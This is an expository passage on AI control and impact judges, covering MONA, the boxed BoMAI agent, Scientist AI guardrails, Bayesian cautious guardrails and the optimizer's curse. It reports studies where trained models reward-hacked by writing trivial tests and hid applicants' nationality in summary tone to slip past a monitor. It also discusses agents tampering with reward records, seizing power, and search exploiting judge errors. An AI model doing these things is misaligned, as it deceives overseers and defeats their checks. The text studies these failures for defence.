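A filter on a company's server can list every file, so its record of the disk may be more exact than the car filter's measurement of the distance to the wall. It has less information about other machines, such as whether an outside system has accepted a payment request. When an agent works among people, the relevant state includes what those people believe and intend, which no sensor measures.

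Software also has no natural equivalent of a maximum acceleration. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Designers can impose limits, such as permissions and quotas, and they can build an equivalent of brakes. Suppose the company keeps a copy of every deleted file for 100 days on a machine that the agent can't reach. If the agent deletes the archive that billing needs, as in plan B, the quarterly billing run fails within those 100 days and someone restores the archive. The filter can therefore permit this deletion without forecasting the billing run. It can also permit plan C, the harmless deletion that the cautious judges blocked.

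This arrangement assumes that people will notice within 100 days if an important file is missing, which could be wrong for a file that a program reads once a year. The copies also take up space, and restoring a file doesn't undo the delay to the bills. Many of an agent's effects on people can't be reversed like this, because nobody can make a customer forget an email. Nobody knows an upper limit on how far a message will spread or how many people it will persuade.

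Limits imposed in software hold only while the software enforcing them works. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee depends on the decision module and the safety controller running correctly in every control cycle, and a fault in the operating system can crash either one. A car's planner can't change the friction of its tyres, but an agent with administrator rights might be able to switch off its own filter, which is a reason to run the filter on a separate machine.

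For a car approaching a wall, the list of dangerous states is short. For an agent working on a server, a designer can easily list the loss of production data but not every other harm, and a filter guards against only the harms listed. For an agent that interacts with people, even the list is contentious, because people disagree about which changes to someone's opinions count as damage.

Even with a complete list, one must still work out which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as a constraint on safe switching in current Simplex designs. Hobbs and colleagues add that methods for computing safe states in advance generally don't scale to complex systems with many variables, and may leave out many of the safe states. Armstrong and Levinstein's description of the world has millions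 or billions of variables, far too many for such methods.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) think limiting an agent's actions is sensible in well-understood settings but not enough for general-purpose AI, because the real world usually offers very many ways to do something. In *MONA*, they limit the agent's planning instead.

They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total reward over a whole task. It therefore reinforces an early step that achieves nothing by itself but sets up a large reward later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step:

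r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. A plan that the overseer can't follow earns no extra approval, and the rewards it brings later don't count towards the steps that set it up. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to adopt the plan, even if the agent understands it perfectly.

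Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a causal diagram. When a MONA agent chooses a step, it has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

In disk-space plan E, the agent changes a retention setting, and a nightly job deletes the archive a week later. Ordinary training would reward the change for the disk space it eventually frees. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no use for the change doesn't approve it, so the agent doesn't learn plan E. But plan B deletes the archive in one step, and an overseer who knows nothing about billing sees only that this frees a lot of space and approves it. The same overseer may also approve plan E if the agent explains that the new setting will free space.

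### The MONA experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, according to a separate set of tests.

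The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

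The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never penalised it. When the experimenters swapped only the nationalities, its decisions became much worse. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference to it. The monitor didn't detect the code in either case. MONA prevented the code because a useful hint in the summary earned no reward at the summary step.

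The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place in a gridworld. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the task. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the data the original team released and adds a pilot in which a trained classifier replaces the perfect overseer.

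| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (pilot) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the 99.9% result was achieved with an overseer who knows the right answer. The last row is the best result for a learned overseer, but it is weak evidence of safety because Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of the pilot's settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might make the agent more competent or bring the hacking back.

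### What the overseer still has to predict

MONA's overseer doesn't have to detect a harmful plan, but the quality of its predictions limits how useful the agent can be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the MONA agent is optimal too. If approval is instead based on an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. An overseer that can't predict as well as the best policy may therefore have to accept some loss of performance.

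The MONA paper says that MONA agents will earn less reward than ordinary ones "almost by definition". Its example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move would not have approved it. The paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, because people can probably still detect and correct their reward hacking.

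Helping a weak overseer by showing it what a step leads to can undo the protection. In a version of the loan experiment, approval for a summary depended on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading it. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. A better forecaster can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

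Designers also have to choose how much the agent may do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely smaller than any single step with an unacceptably dangerous effect, and they acknowledge that the right size is uncertain for a far more capable agent. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without learning to block it. The experimenters knew how many steps the hack required, so a designer who doesn't know the length of the shortest harmful plan would have to guess conservatively. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this training, so an agent might still pursue long plans for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

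### The boxed agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI plans only for reward within the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the episode's reward. Taking over the world therefore wouldn't increase its reward, even if it foresaw exactly how to do so.

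This reasoning fails if the agent is wrong about where its reward comes from. Suppose the operator types in each reward, and a computer outside the room later records it. One world model treats what the operator types as the reward, and another treats the later record as the reward. As long as nobody has altered a record, both fit everything the agent has seen. An agent using the second model has a reason to get the record altered after the operator leaves. Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if, roughly, nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect its reward for the current episode.

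To favour benign models, they have the agent start with less confidence in models that need more memory. Let β set the severity of this penalty, which increases as β approaches 0. Their safety theorem is

lim_{β→0} P(from some episode onwards, the agent's world model is always benign) = 1.

A severe enough penalty brings the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models as close to 1 as desired. By a second theorem, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who sometimes acts in its place while it learns.

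The safety theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, the assumption that a non-benign model needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one if its predictions are close enough to the truth. The idea is that representing the world outside the room as well as the room takes extra memory. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that successful agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments. This fits the general idea, but it doesn't test models that differ only in where they place the reward.

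The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the period before then. They expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run.

If the assumptions hold, designers can remove the agent's motive for seizing power without forecasting its effects. But the theorem is about the agent's plans, and the operator can still use its answers outside the room. Suppose the operator asks for a script to free disk space. The agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it may write a script that deletes the billing archive. The operator then takes the script outside and runs it, and the billing run fails. The agent had no reason to want or prevent that failure.

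Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward favours correct answers only to the extent that the operator can recognise them. They don't consider deception by such an agent dangerous, because people could learn from a faulty answer and ask in a later episode for the best argument against the next proposal. That works when the damage can be repaired, as when someone can restore a lost archive, but less well if the first faulty answer does irreparable damage. The operator can always prevent harm by not using an answer, which is one reason Cohen and colleagues doubt that the agent could blackmail anyone. But an answer is useful only if someone uses it, and someone must first judge what it would do in the world. The parity claim applies to that judgment.

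### Which reading of the parity claim fails

The braking filter shows that a judge doesn't have to predict as well as the agent, even on the variables that matter. A planner that has already chosen its next commands can predict where the car will be in half a second. The filter can only establish that the car will have moved between about 4.4 m, if the planner brakes fully, and 5.25 m, if it accelerates as hard as it can. The filter predicts the car's position, the one variable that matters, less well than the planner does, but it still prevents the collision because it has a reliable upper bound on how far the car will move.

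That bound comes from facts about engines and tyres. On a server, it can come from permissions. World models with formal proofs are meant to supply bounds in more complicated settings. Where nobody has a bound, as with a persuasive message or an answer from a boxed agent, a judge can be sure of not underestimating the impact only by giving the maximum score, which also blocks useful answers.

Some bounds also hold up better than others as the agent becomes more capable. The 17.35 m bound stays correct however clever the planner becomes, because better planning doesn't change what the engine and brakes can do. A rule that lets an agent delete only temporary files is less secure, since a more capable agent might persuade an administrator to delete the archive for it.

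## Using a separate predictor as the judge

When permissions and physical limits don't usefully bound an agent's impact, the judge has to forecast what a plan will do. That forecast could come from a separate model that has no task of its own. The company could ask this model how likely the next billing run is to fail if the agent deletes an archive, and a simple program could then use the answer to permit or refuse the deletion.

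An independent predictor avoids one weakness of self-scoring. In plan D, the agent had a reason to corrupt its own world model because a false forecast let it free more disk space. A predictor that gains nothing from free disk space has no such reason to understate the harm, but it can still lack information. Without access to the billing code, it may mistakenly predict that deleting the archive is safe.

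### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. One part generates theories to explain observed data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts assign probabilities to their outputs. As a guardrail, the system would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause various harms, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set.

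They expect more computing power to make such a system safer and more accurate, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with current AI systems, which in some experiments became more prone to deception as they were trained with more computation.

A forecast can also change the event it is about. If a warning that billing will fail leads someone to save the archive, the warning turns out to be false. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence, so that it can't make a forecast come true by announcing it.

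A more detailed design comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system's construction and use into three stages.

The first stage converts most training text into records of who claimed what. If a configuration file contained the comment "old archive, safe to delete", the training data would record that someone wrote this comment, but not whether it is true. The predictor then has to explain what people write, which makes it less likely to imitate them.

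In the second stage, developers train a predictor Q to approximate the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from some starting beliefs and the data. Training never rewards Q for what happens after someone uses its answers, a condition the paper calls consequence-invariance.

In the third stage, ordinary code queries Q for the predicted odds of harm if the system acts and if it abstains. If acting raises the predicted odds by more than a set amount, the code blocks the action.

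This comparison is a kind of impact measure that uses abstention as the baseline and looks for specific listed harms rather than change in general. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that telling the user this estimate would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

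If the chance of harm without the answer were 1% (an invented figure), the answer would raise the odds about 42-fold. The odds would rise by the same factor if the answer increased the chance from 0.01% to 0.42%. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty uses the difference between the probabilities, which is 29 percentage points in the first case and less than half a point in the second. A guardrail that compares odds is therefore much stricter about rare harms than their penalty is.

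Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They argue that a predictor could cause serious harm on purpose only by underestimating risks in a coordinated way over many questions. They also argue that such predictors are a tiny fraction of those that training could produce, and that training does not reward the coordination. The proof relies on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare the dangerous predictors are.

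The bound covers hidden goals in the predictor but not mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures safety by the posterior, which can be wrong about the world. One wrong forecast is enough to let the agent delete the billing archive, so a predictor that never learned about billing could allow the deletion without contradicting the theorem.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say agency rests on affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit the first two and pursue the third. If judging an agent's impact requires predicting as well as the agent does, their judge may meet that requirement, because they set out to make it highly intelligent. They are betting that a system with that much foresight and no goals is easier to trust than an agent that scores itself.

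Much of the design has not been built yet. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting the training text but provides no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety argument as formal but dependent on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

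### Using the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

Even an honest predictor may be unable to determine which theory of the world is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how a guardrail could still act safely. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

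Members with absurd theories would then block everything, so the guardrail first discards theories that the evidence has made implausible. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps hypothesis n only if

P(n | data) ≥ α × (P(1 | data) + … + P(n | data)),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining hypothesis gives for the proposed action, and refuses the action if this exceeds a threshold C.

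Suppose that the agent proposes to delete an archive and that the access log shows no reads in the past 30 days. With invented numbers, the judge considers three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Probability before seeing the log | Chance of 30 days without a read | Probability after seeing the log | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads the archive | 60% | 100% | 81.6% | 1% |
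| A program reads it once a quarter | 20% | 67% | 18.1% | 90% |
| A program reads it every week | 20% | 1% | 0.3% | 99% |

With α = 0.05, the guardrail discards the weekly hypothesis and keeps the other two. The higher of their two risk estimates is 90%, which is above the threshold C = 20%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. A guardrail that averaged over all three hypotheses would estimate the risk at 17.4% and allow the deletion.

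If the quarterly program exists, 100 days without a read means it skipped a run. If the chance of a skipped run is 1%, the probability of the quarterly hypothesis falls to 0.33% and the guardrail discards it too. The highest remaining estimate is 1%, so the agent may delete the archive. If the log had shown a quarterly read, the guardrail would have kept refusing. The guardrail can therefore eventually permit plan C while still blocking plan B, and it errs towards caution until then.

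Let P* be the probability the judge assigned to the true hypothesis before seeing any data. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, at every time and for every action.

This is because evidence seldom counts heavily against the truth. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the reciprocal of its probability doesn't increase on average, so the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true hypothesis's probability never falls below δP*, which is more than α, and the guardrail never discards it.

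In the example, suppose a program reads the archive once a quarter, so that P* = 0.2. With α = 0.05, δ has to be above 0.25, and the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 75%. To raise that to 99%, the designer has to set α below 0.002. But if nothing uses the archive, the quarterly hypothesis, at 0.33%, is then still not ruled out after 100 days without a read, and the agent has to wait another quarter before it can delete the archive.

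Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and the player has to infer from the payouts which features raise a lever's average payout. A payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode and ends the game, so seeking large payouts conflicts with safety.

With α close to 0, the guardrail refused almost every lever. With α close to 1, it seldom refused, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the explosion risk of levers whose true risk was 50%. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses.

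One guardrail in the experiment was given the true hypothesis. With a low threshold, it almost eliminated explosions, and the player generally earned more than with the averaging guardrail. But explosions were common when the threshold allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The game doesn't test a judge with less knowledge than the agent, since the player and the other guardrails learned from the same payouts, and the hypotheses always included the true one.

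### Whether the bound needs parity

In the disk-space example, the judge gives the quarterly program only an 18% chance, while an agent that has seen the billing code is sure of it. The judge's suspicion is still enough to stop the deletion. The judge only has to treat what the agent knows as a serious possibility.

Even that can be hard. Suppose a tax program reads the archive once a year. None of the three hypotheses includes a yearly read, so after 100 days without a read the guardrail permits the deletion. Bengio and colleagues' proof requires the true hypothesis to start with a probability above zero, and here it starts at zero. If the true hypothesis is missing, more data may favour whichever hypothesis best predicts the log, but a hypothesis can predict the log perfectly and still be wrong about tax returns.

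A designer could add a vague hypothesis, such as "some unknown program needs this file". But if no evidence can count against that hypothesis, the guardrail will keep it and go on refusing. Bengio and colleagues list such excessive caution among their open problems and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. To become useful, the judge has to learn some of what the agent knows about which files matter.

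In one respect, the proof requires more of the predictor than matching the agent. Its true hypothesis is a complete account of how the observations arise, including those unrelated to the archive. The agent may know the billing code without having such an account. Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that work with partial explanations, just as people can describe what could go wrong without modelling the whole world.

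The judge might also need as much computing power as the agent. For every proposed action, it has to find the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible. This is easy with three hypotheses, but a useful judge might have to search more than anyone could list, and Bengio and colleagues expect finding the plausible set to be much harder than estimating how probable each hypothesis is. They propose approximating the search with neural networks, but the proof doesn't cover the networks' mistakes. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimates. If the agent can use more computing power to find plans than the judge can use to find ways those plans could go wrong, the bound may fail even if one of the hypotheses is true.

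The cautious rule helps with one form of tampering. Suppose one hypothesis counts a billing run as failed when it actually fails, and another when the log records a failure. Until somebody tampers with the log, both predict the same data, so the evidence can't separate them. Averaging the two could let the log-based hypothesis outweigh the other. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the hypothesis about real failures also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse a plan to edit the log before the first edit is made.

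### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a broader programme for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Bengio and colleagues (2024) summarise its three components as a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable situations, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification.

On the company's server, the world model might describe which programs read which files, and the specification might require every scheduled program to find the files it needs. The verifier would go through the schedule, find that the billing program reads the archive, and reject plan B. It wouldn't have to be good at forecasting, because the world model would supply all its information about consequences.

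The main objection to the programme is that nobody has proved that the world model is right. If the model omits the billing program, the verifier can produce a flawless proof that plan B is safe and the billing run will still fail, because the proof covers only what is in the model. Proving things about a world model that includes people would be harder still, since no one has a complete description of how people behave.

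One reply is to build the world model as a set of hypotheses with probabilities, and to guarantee a limit on risk instead of a certainty. The Bayesian bound works this way, and it lets the judge act safely before it has identified the right hypothesis. This only weakens the objection, because somebody still has to make sure that the set includes a true hypothesis. The objection also has less force for parts of the world that people designed. A company can read its own access rules, but it can only guess how a customer will respond to an email. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an open question whether the programme can succeed.

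### Predicting what a code change will break

Two studies from October 2026 test learned predictors of consequences. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem much like plan B. A coding agent changes one part of a software system, and all the tests for that part pass, but other programs that depend on it break. The predictor has to identify those programs in advance.

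Su and colleagues built synthetic systems of four to seven services, made changes and recorded what broke. They trained a coding model with 3 billion parameters on 360 of these records. The same model then acted as the agent, listing the programs that a planned change might affect and choosing which to fix before the change went ahead. The score starts at 1 and drops by 0.25 for each service left broken, 0.05 for each preventive fix and 0.05 for making the change. The study also used real software libraries, where a failure means another project's tests fail.

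| Agent (3 billion parameters) | Score, synthetic systems | Services left broken per task | Score, real libraries | Services left broken per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on consequences | 0.721 | 0.600 | 0.453 | 0.387 |
| Trained by the CWM method | 0.740 | 0.499 | 0.548 | 0.351 |
| Trained by the Qwen-AgentWorld method | 0.754 | 0.447 | 0.571 | 0.360 |
| Software World Model | 0.773 | 0.363 | 0.613 | 0.309 |

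CWM and Qwen-AgentWorld train models to predict what the agent itself will observe. On synthetic systems, the share of affected programs that the agent listed before acting rose from 44% without consequence training to 59% with the Software World Model. On real libraries, it rose from 28% to only 50%.

These figures don't show that a small judge can predict as well as a larger agent, because one model did both jobs. Su and colleagues also built their own 3-billion-parameter versions of the rival systems. They didn't compare against the original CWM, which has 32 billion parameters, or the original Qwen-AgentWorld models, which have 35 billion or more. The study also had no control group with ordinary additional training, so some of the gain may have come from training in general.

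Further experiments used a separate predictor with 0.5 billion parameters and scored its forecasts by F1, which combines the share of predicted failures that happened with the share of actual failures that the model predicted. A perfect forecast scores 1. On synthetic systems, the predictor scored 0.571, compared with 0.431 for a method that predicts failure for every program with a recorded dependency on the changed part.

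The smallest model, a logistic regression, did best. It applies a simple statistical formula to a few features of the change and the recorded dependencies, and it had a higher F1 than the language model. This is the closest either study comes to showing a small specialised predictor matching a larger system, and it suggests that a judge for a narrow question may not need broad intelligence. But Su and colleagues compared the regression with another predictor, not with an agent that was choosing plans, and tested it on the kinds of system it had learned from.

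Missing information may limit a predictor more than its size does. In the synthetic systems, 34.8% of the programs that broke depended on the changed part only through links missing from the recorded dependencies. Su and colleagues prove that any predictor that sees only the change and the recorded dependencies has a minimum average error that training can't remove. An agent that has read the billing code would then have an advantage over a much larger judge that hasn't. The learned predictor found some failures through missing links, but its F1 for them on real libraries was only 0.198, compared with 0.137 for the dependency method.

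Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to which predictor led to good decisions. The experimenters had each predictor rank alternative changes, then counted how many more services broke under its top choice than under the best available change. The dependency method's choices broke 1.430 more services on average, and the small predictor's broke 0.593 more. Across the predictors, the number of extra broken services correlated more strongly with the accuracy of pairwise rankings (−0.93) than with F1 (−0.56). That fits the disk-space example, where the judge only had to rank the plans correctly.

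The small predictor's forecasts were useful, but testing the programs was often better. The penalty for a preventive fix was a fifth of the penalty for a broken service, so the best simple rule was to fix any program with more than a 20% chance of breaking. Plans made with this rule scored 0.757, compared with 0.685 for the dependency method. Testing every program scored 0.826 when each test carried a penalty of 0.01, and 0.780 when the penalty was 0.02.

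Running a full trial before every change scored 0.823, with an average of 0.050 spent on testing. Using the predictor to decide which changes needed a trial run gave the same score and reduced the spending to 0.010. A judge that can't foresee a failure may still be able to tell which changes need testing. This helps only if a trial run is possible, which it is for a code change but not for an email to a customer.

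### Simulating actions before choosing one

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tests separate predictors more directly, though in much simpler worlds. Each world consists of 10 or 20 numerical variables that influence one another over time, and an action sets one or two of them. A planner considers six actions, uses a predictor to simulate three steps after each one, and discards any action predicted to push a chosen safety variable over its limit. If no action passes, the planner does nothing.

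For each variable, the main predictor learns a separate rule and which other variables affect it. Madapathi compared it with three less structured neural networks. All of them learned from 10,000 steps in which actions set one variable at a time. The rates of safety violations are scaled so that 0 is the rate with a predictor that knows the true rules and 1 is the rate with a predictor that expects nothing to change.

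| Predictor | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each observed variable | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best less structured network | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Separate rules for variables that the model invents | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Separate rules, with the true links supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

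The first difference in the top two rows is within the noise. The advantage was clearer when actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training. The predictor had learned a rule for each variable, so it could combine rules to forecast an unfamiliar action. This is encouraging for a judge that must assess plans unlike any in its record.

The predictor's advantage depended on being given the right variables. When it had to invent its own, acting on one real variable didn't correspond to acting on one invented variable, and it predicted worse than all the others. A judge on a server might do well if its variables were files and programs, but badly if it had to identify the important parts of the system itself.

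Telling the less structured networks which variables an action sets directly also reduced violations. For one of them, the result in the 10-variable worlds improved from 0.49 to 0.38. A person can write down this sort of fact for a software tool without being able to forecast its later effects.

Madapathi also reports a failure outside the training range. He has withdrawn an earlier version's claim that the structured predictor cut safety violations 36-fold compared with a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. He withdrew it because the test had mostly measured how the predictors handled unfamiliar values. The unsafe actions set variables to values between 1.6 and 2.5, while training had covered only −1.5 to 1.5. The transformer led to unsafe choices in 15.6% of cases, which fell to 2.0% when Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside the training range.

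A capable agent is likely to propose unfamiliar actions, so this failure counts in favour of the parity claim. But neither study tested an agent that knew more than its judge. Madapathi's planner chose from a ready-made list and knew only what the predictor forecast, and the study used no language model. Su and colleagues assume that a predictor will be used on systems similar to those it was trained on. A direct test would use one fixed predictor to judge increasingly capable agents.

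### Who checks the predictor

As with self-scoring, people who can't foresee the failed billing run can't check the forecast themselves. They might ask a second predictor, but if the parity claim is right, that predictor must be about as good as the first, and people would then need a way to check it too.

LawZero's guardrail doesn't escape this regress, because the same predictor answers a question and estimates the harm the answer might do. This works for the toxin, whose danger the predictor has learned about. It doesn't help if the predictor has never learned about billing, since that gap affects both the answer and the harm estimate. A second predictor would catch the error only if it didn't make the same one.

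Bengio and colleagues try to end the regress with their 2026 argument about training. People would check the training procedure and the proof once, instead of verifying each forecast. If the assumptions hold, this gives them reason to believe the predictor is honest. They would still need to find out how well it predicts, for example by checking its record on earlier forecasts.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recommend combining the predictor with other safeguards. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Conventional software and independent verifiers check whether the agent has authority to act and has identified the right target.

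Such checks can catch some of the predictor's mistakes without predicting as well as it does. A program can look up whether the agent is allowed to delete an archive without knowing what the archive is for. A trial deletion on a copy of the server goes further, because it produces the consequences instead of forecasting them. But the trial would reveal the problem only if someone also ran the quarterly billing program on the copy, and that person would need some reason to suspect billing.

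## How an agent's search exploits errors in the judge's forecasts

A judge with a good forecasting record can still be wrong about the plan an agent proposes. The record covers plans of every kind, but the agent compares many plans and proposes the one with the best score. A plan can score well because it would do little damage or because the judge has made a mistake in its favour.

Whether a weaker judge is good enough depends partly on how often the agent's search selects for the judge's errors. When it does, the judge will be least reliable on the plans that the agent carries out. If the errors are harmless noise, a weaker judge is just less precise.

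### The lowest of many scores

Suppose an agent has n plans that do the task equally well and have the same true impact R. The judge gives plan i the score

S_i = R + σZ_i

where σ is the spread of the judge's errors and the Z_i are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. This judge has no bias, since its average error on a randomly chosen plan is zero. But the agent takes the plan with the lowest score, and that is the plan whose impact the judge underestimates most. The average underestimate is σ times the average of the largest of n such draws.

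| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the chosen plan | Margin that covers all the plans, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.64σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.57σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.28σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.88σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.32σ |

An agent can exploit the judge's errors just by comparing the scores of its options and choosing the lowest, even if it doesn't know the judge makes mistakes and doesn't intend to deceive it. Searching more options increases how much the judge underestimates the chosen option's impact, even though the judge is as good as before.

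Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The optimizer's curse*. They show that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a spread of one. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

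The last column of the table applies to a judge meant to give an upper bound on impact. The margin ε it needs grows with the number of plans the agent can propose. If the judge's errors are normally distributed, the margin grows slowly, so halving the errors more than offsets an increase from a hundred plans to a million.

The calculation doesn't include the agent's skill at prediction. The errors could come from a weak judge, a separate predictor or the agent itself, so an agent that scores its own plans also underestimates the impact of the one it picks. Using a judge that predicts as well as the agent therefore doesn't remove the effect, but keeping σ small compared with the width of the search reduces it.

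### When the plans really differ

The worst case for this calculation is when the plans have equal true impact, because the errors alone determine which plan wins. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007.

Suppose instead that the true impacts have an average of 5 and a spread of 1, and that the judge's errors also have a spread of 1. The lowest of 100 scores is then 1.45 on average, while the plan with that score has an average true impact of 3.23. The judge therefore underestimates the plan's impact by 1.77 on average. The search still finds a plan with less impact than one picked at random, which would average 5.

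A designer who knows both spreads can correct the figure by moving every score towards the average. Here the right correction is to halve each score's distance from 5, which turns 1.45 into 3.23. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this sort of correction. If the noise is ordinary, the correction can largely fix the optimizer's curse.

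Correcting the judge's forecast doesn't work for plan B, which deletes the archive that billing needs. The one-step judge underestimated the plan's impact because its world model didn't include a billing run. Errors like this are rare and large, and the judge has no estimate of their size to base a correction on.

Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has such a hidden consequence and that the judge scores it like the rest. An agent that compares 10 plans has a 1% chance of including at least one such plan, and the chance rises to 9.5% for 100 plans and 63% for 1,000. A wider search makes the agent more likely to choose a bad plan when bad plans also score better on the task. If the agent instead chose at random among plans with similar scores, its chance of taking a bad one would stay at one in 1,000. Plan B scored better because deleting something important often frees more space than deleting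 something trivial. If bad plans have this advantage, an agent that compares 1,000 plans would choose one like B more often than not.

Yudkowsky discusses errors of this kind in *Low impact*, where he argues that capable agents will find impacts the measure doesn't count. The normal distribution understates his worry because it makes large errors extremely rare and unrelated to how useful a plan is.

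### A judge that makes different mistakes

An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one whose score is mistakenly high. If the company doesn't let the agent use a second judge's scores in its search, that judge's errors don't influence which plan wins, except where they resemble the agent's own errors.

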